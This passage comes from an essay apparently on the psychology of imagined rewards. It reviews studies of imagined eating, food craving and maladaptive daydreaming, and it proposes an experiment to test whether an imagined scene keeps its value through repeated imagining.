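Replications of Morewedge's experiment have had mixed results. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated it with a larger sample as part of a project covering 21 social science studies, and FORRT's *Thought for Food* reports that this replication clearly succeeded (p = 0.0006). Michele's *How imagination influences consummation*, a Czech study of 77 students, found no significant effect. The larger replication deserves more weight because the Czech sample is small.

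In *Think Yourself Slim?*, Andersen, Byrne and Wang (2022) compared imagined eating with real eating. They recruited 300 people at a Danish food festival. Each person ate 30 M&Ms, imagined eating 30, or imagined putting 30 tokens into a laundry machine, and rated how much they enjoyed a real M&M before and after the task. Enjoyment fell by about 33 points in the group that ate and by about 9 points in each of the two groups that imagined. The group that ate also wanted about half as many additional M&Ms as the other groups did.

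Imagining M&Ms therefore had no more effect than imagining laundry. The festival may have been too distracting for vivid imagery, and participants typically spent only 3.4 seconds on an imagined sweet, compared with 9 seconds on a real one. But Andersen and colleagues describe online studies with about 1,200 people and similar timing in which imagining three sweets increased desire and imagining 30 brought it back down. This could explain why imagining food sometimes makes people hungry for it and sometimes puts them off. The first few images may bring the food's value to mind, and later ones may reduce it.

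### Thirty imagined cookies

In *Assessing the relationship between food-related mental imagery and appetite* (Hames, McCormack and colleagues, 2026), 44 people imagined eating a chocolate cookie 30 times, for 10 seconds each, and after each trial rated how much they liked the cookie they had just seen in a picture. Their average rating fell from 69 out of 100 in the first three trials to 63 in the last three. Their ratings of real cookies they tasted before and after the trials didn't change significantly, and neither did their hunger.

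If the ratings kept falling by the same proportion each time, they would take about 200 repetitions to halve, whereas extinction at a learning rate of 0.2 would halve a value in about three trials. The brain may learn very slowly from imagined disappointments, as Byrnes proposes, or something else may keep the value up, such as the piece of real cookie the participants had just tasted.

The ratings are also an imperfect measure, because participants judged the food in the picture, not the pleasure of imagining it. A person could tire of imagining cookies and still rate them highly. The experiment had no group that looked at the pictures without imagining anything, so the decline could come from seeing the same ten pictures three times each. Thirty trials are also too few to show whether the decline would level off or continue to zero.

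Another of their experiments bears on the claim that hunger overrides daydreams. Fifty-nine people imagined the flavour and texture of snacks once after fasting overnight and once after breakfast. Hunger made imagined flavours more vivid, easier to produce and quicker to come to mind, but had no significant effect on imagined textures. So hunger seems, at least by people's own account, to strengthen food fantasies rather than simply push them aside in favour of action, though the fantasies still don't seem to satisfy the need.

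### Craving: pleasant, then painful

A fantasy that grows stronger without satisfying is close to what people describe as a craving. *Imaginary Relish and Exquisite Torture* (Kavanagh, Andrade and May, 2005) presents a theory of desire based on such fantasies. In this theory, a craving begins when a thought of the desired thing intrudes, perhaps because of hunger or a smell. If the thought is appealing, the person elaborates it by vividly imagining the taste or feel. This is pleasant at first, but it also makes the person more aware of what they lack, which is painful. The discomfort can then set off more thoughts of the same thing.

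In the cake loop, borrowed value alone produces a similar sequence, with a gain when the thought begins and losses afterwards. A theory of triggered reward can also explain this sequence if the thought brings a small reward but draws attention to hunger, which brings a larger punishment.

It is harder to explain why people return to a thought that has become painful. If the errors cancel or the punishment outweighs the reward, people should learn to avoid the thought. Involuntary attention could bring it back, as it does for the worried parent. Wanting without liking could do the same, as in the cocaine users who kept pressing for a dose they said they couldn't feel. In both cases the thought would recur without being rewarding, so recurrence alone doesn't show that a thought is a reward.

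Food craving depends on sensory imagery. Hames and colleagues cite research in which people with more vivid flavour imagery had cravings more often, and experiments in which smelling or imagining an unrelated odour reduced food cravings. The experiments suggest that imagery helps to maintain a craving, because the odour occupies the same senses that the imagery uses. They don't show whether imagery works by triggering a reward signal, recalling the value of past meals or making the person notice that they are hungry.

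### People who can't stop daydreaming

A few people behave much as the objection predicts. Eli Somer, a clinical psychologist, introduced the term "maladaptive daydreaming" in 2002 to describe six patients whose elaborate fantasies replaced human company or interfered with their work. Schupak and Rosenthal (2009) described a woman who had spent long periods in fantasy since childhood. She enjoyed her daydreams, but the time they took distressed her. She reported that fluvoxamine, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, helped her control them.

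Surveys suggest that such cases aren't isolated. Bigelsen, Lehrfeld and colleagues (2016) compared 340 people who considered themselves maladaptive daydreamers with 107 who did not. The daydreamers reported spending more than half their waking hours in fantasy, and the others about a sixth. The daydreamers had recognised themselves in descriptions of the condition, so they may not be typical. Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz (2022) estimated that about 2.5 percent of Jewish Israelis have the condition.

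These daydreams are the strongest behavioural evidence that a thought can stay attractive for years without an obvious external reward. In someone who daydreams for hours a day, even very slow extinction could halve a borrowed value within weeks, so something must be preventing or offsetting the decline.

A triggered reward signal is one possible explanation, but there are others. Many of these daydreamers listen to music and pace or rock while they fantasise, and music and movement can be rewarding in themselves. They also invent long plots with new episodes, so they rarely repeat exactly the same thought, like the participants who imagined a new scene with an acquaintance on each trial. Relief may also matter, because daydreaming lets someone who is lonely or anxious temporarily escape distress, and ending a punishment reinforces behaviour much as a reward does.

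In *Trapped in a Daydream* (2018), Soffer-Dudek and Somer had 77 people with the condition keep a diary for two weeks. On days with more intense daydreaming, they reported more negative emotion and more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and those symptoms predicted more daydreaming the next day. This fits a compulsion at least as well as the pursuit of pleasure. Answer (c) would also have to explain why only a few people are affected when everybody can imagine good outcomes. Those affected might have more vivid imagery, a stronger response to it or fewer rewards elsewhere.

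### What choices can reveal

Behaviour can show whether people keep returning to a thought, what they will give up for it and how it changes what they do next. For example, people are willing to pay to recall happy memories. But these measures don't identify the signal responsible, because learners with different internal signals can make identical choices, as Wiewiora's two learners did.

A behavioural experiment could still rule out the simplest form of borrowed value. A few times a day for several months, participants could choose between imagining the same pleasant scene, for a small charge, and imagining a neutral one. The pleasant scene would have to be something they knew would never happen, such as a conversation with a childhood hero who has died. Another group would get a new pleasant scene each time, to show how much of the loss of interest comes from repetition and how much from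 tiring of the task.

If people stopped paying for the fixed scene and didn't start again after a week's break, its value was probably borrowed. If payments levelled off above zero and stayed there for hundreds of repetitions, ordinary extinction would have failed to remove the scene's value. Researchers would still need to find out whether the scene triggered a reward signal, improved people's mood in some other way, or kept its old value because the brain doesn't learn from what it only imagines.
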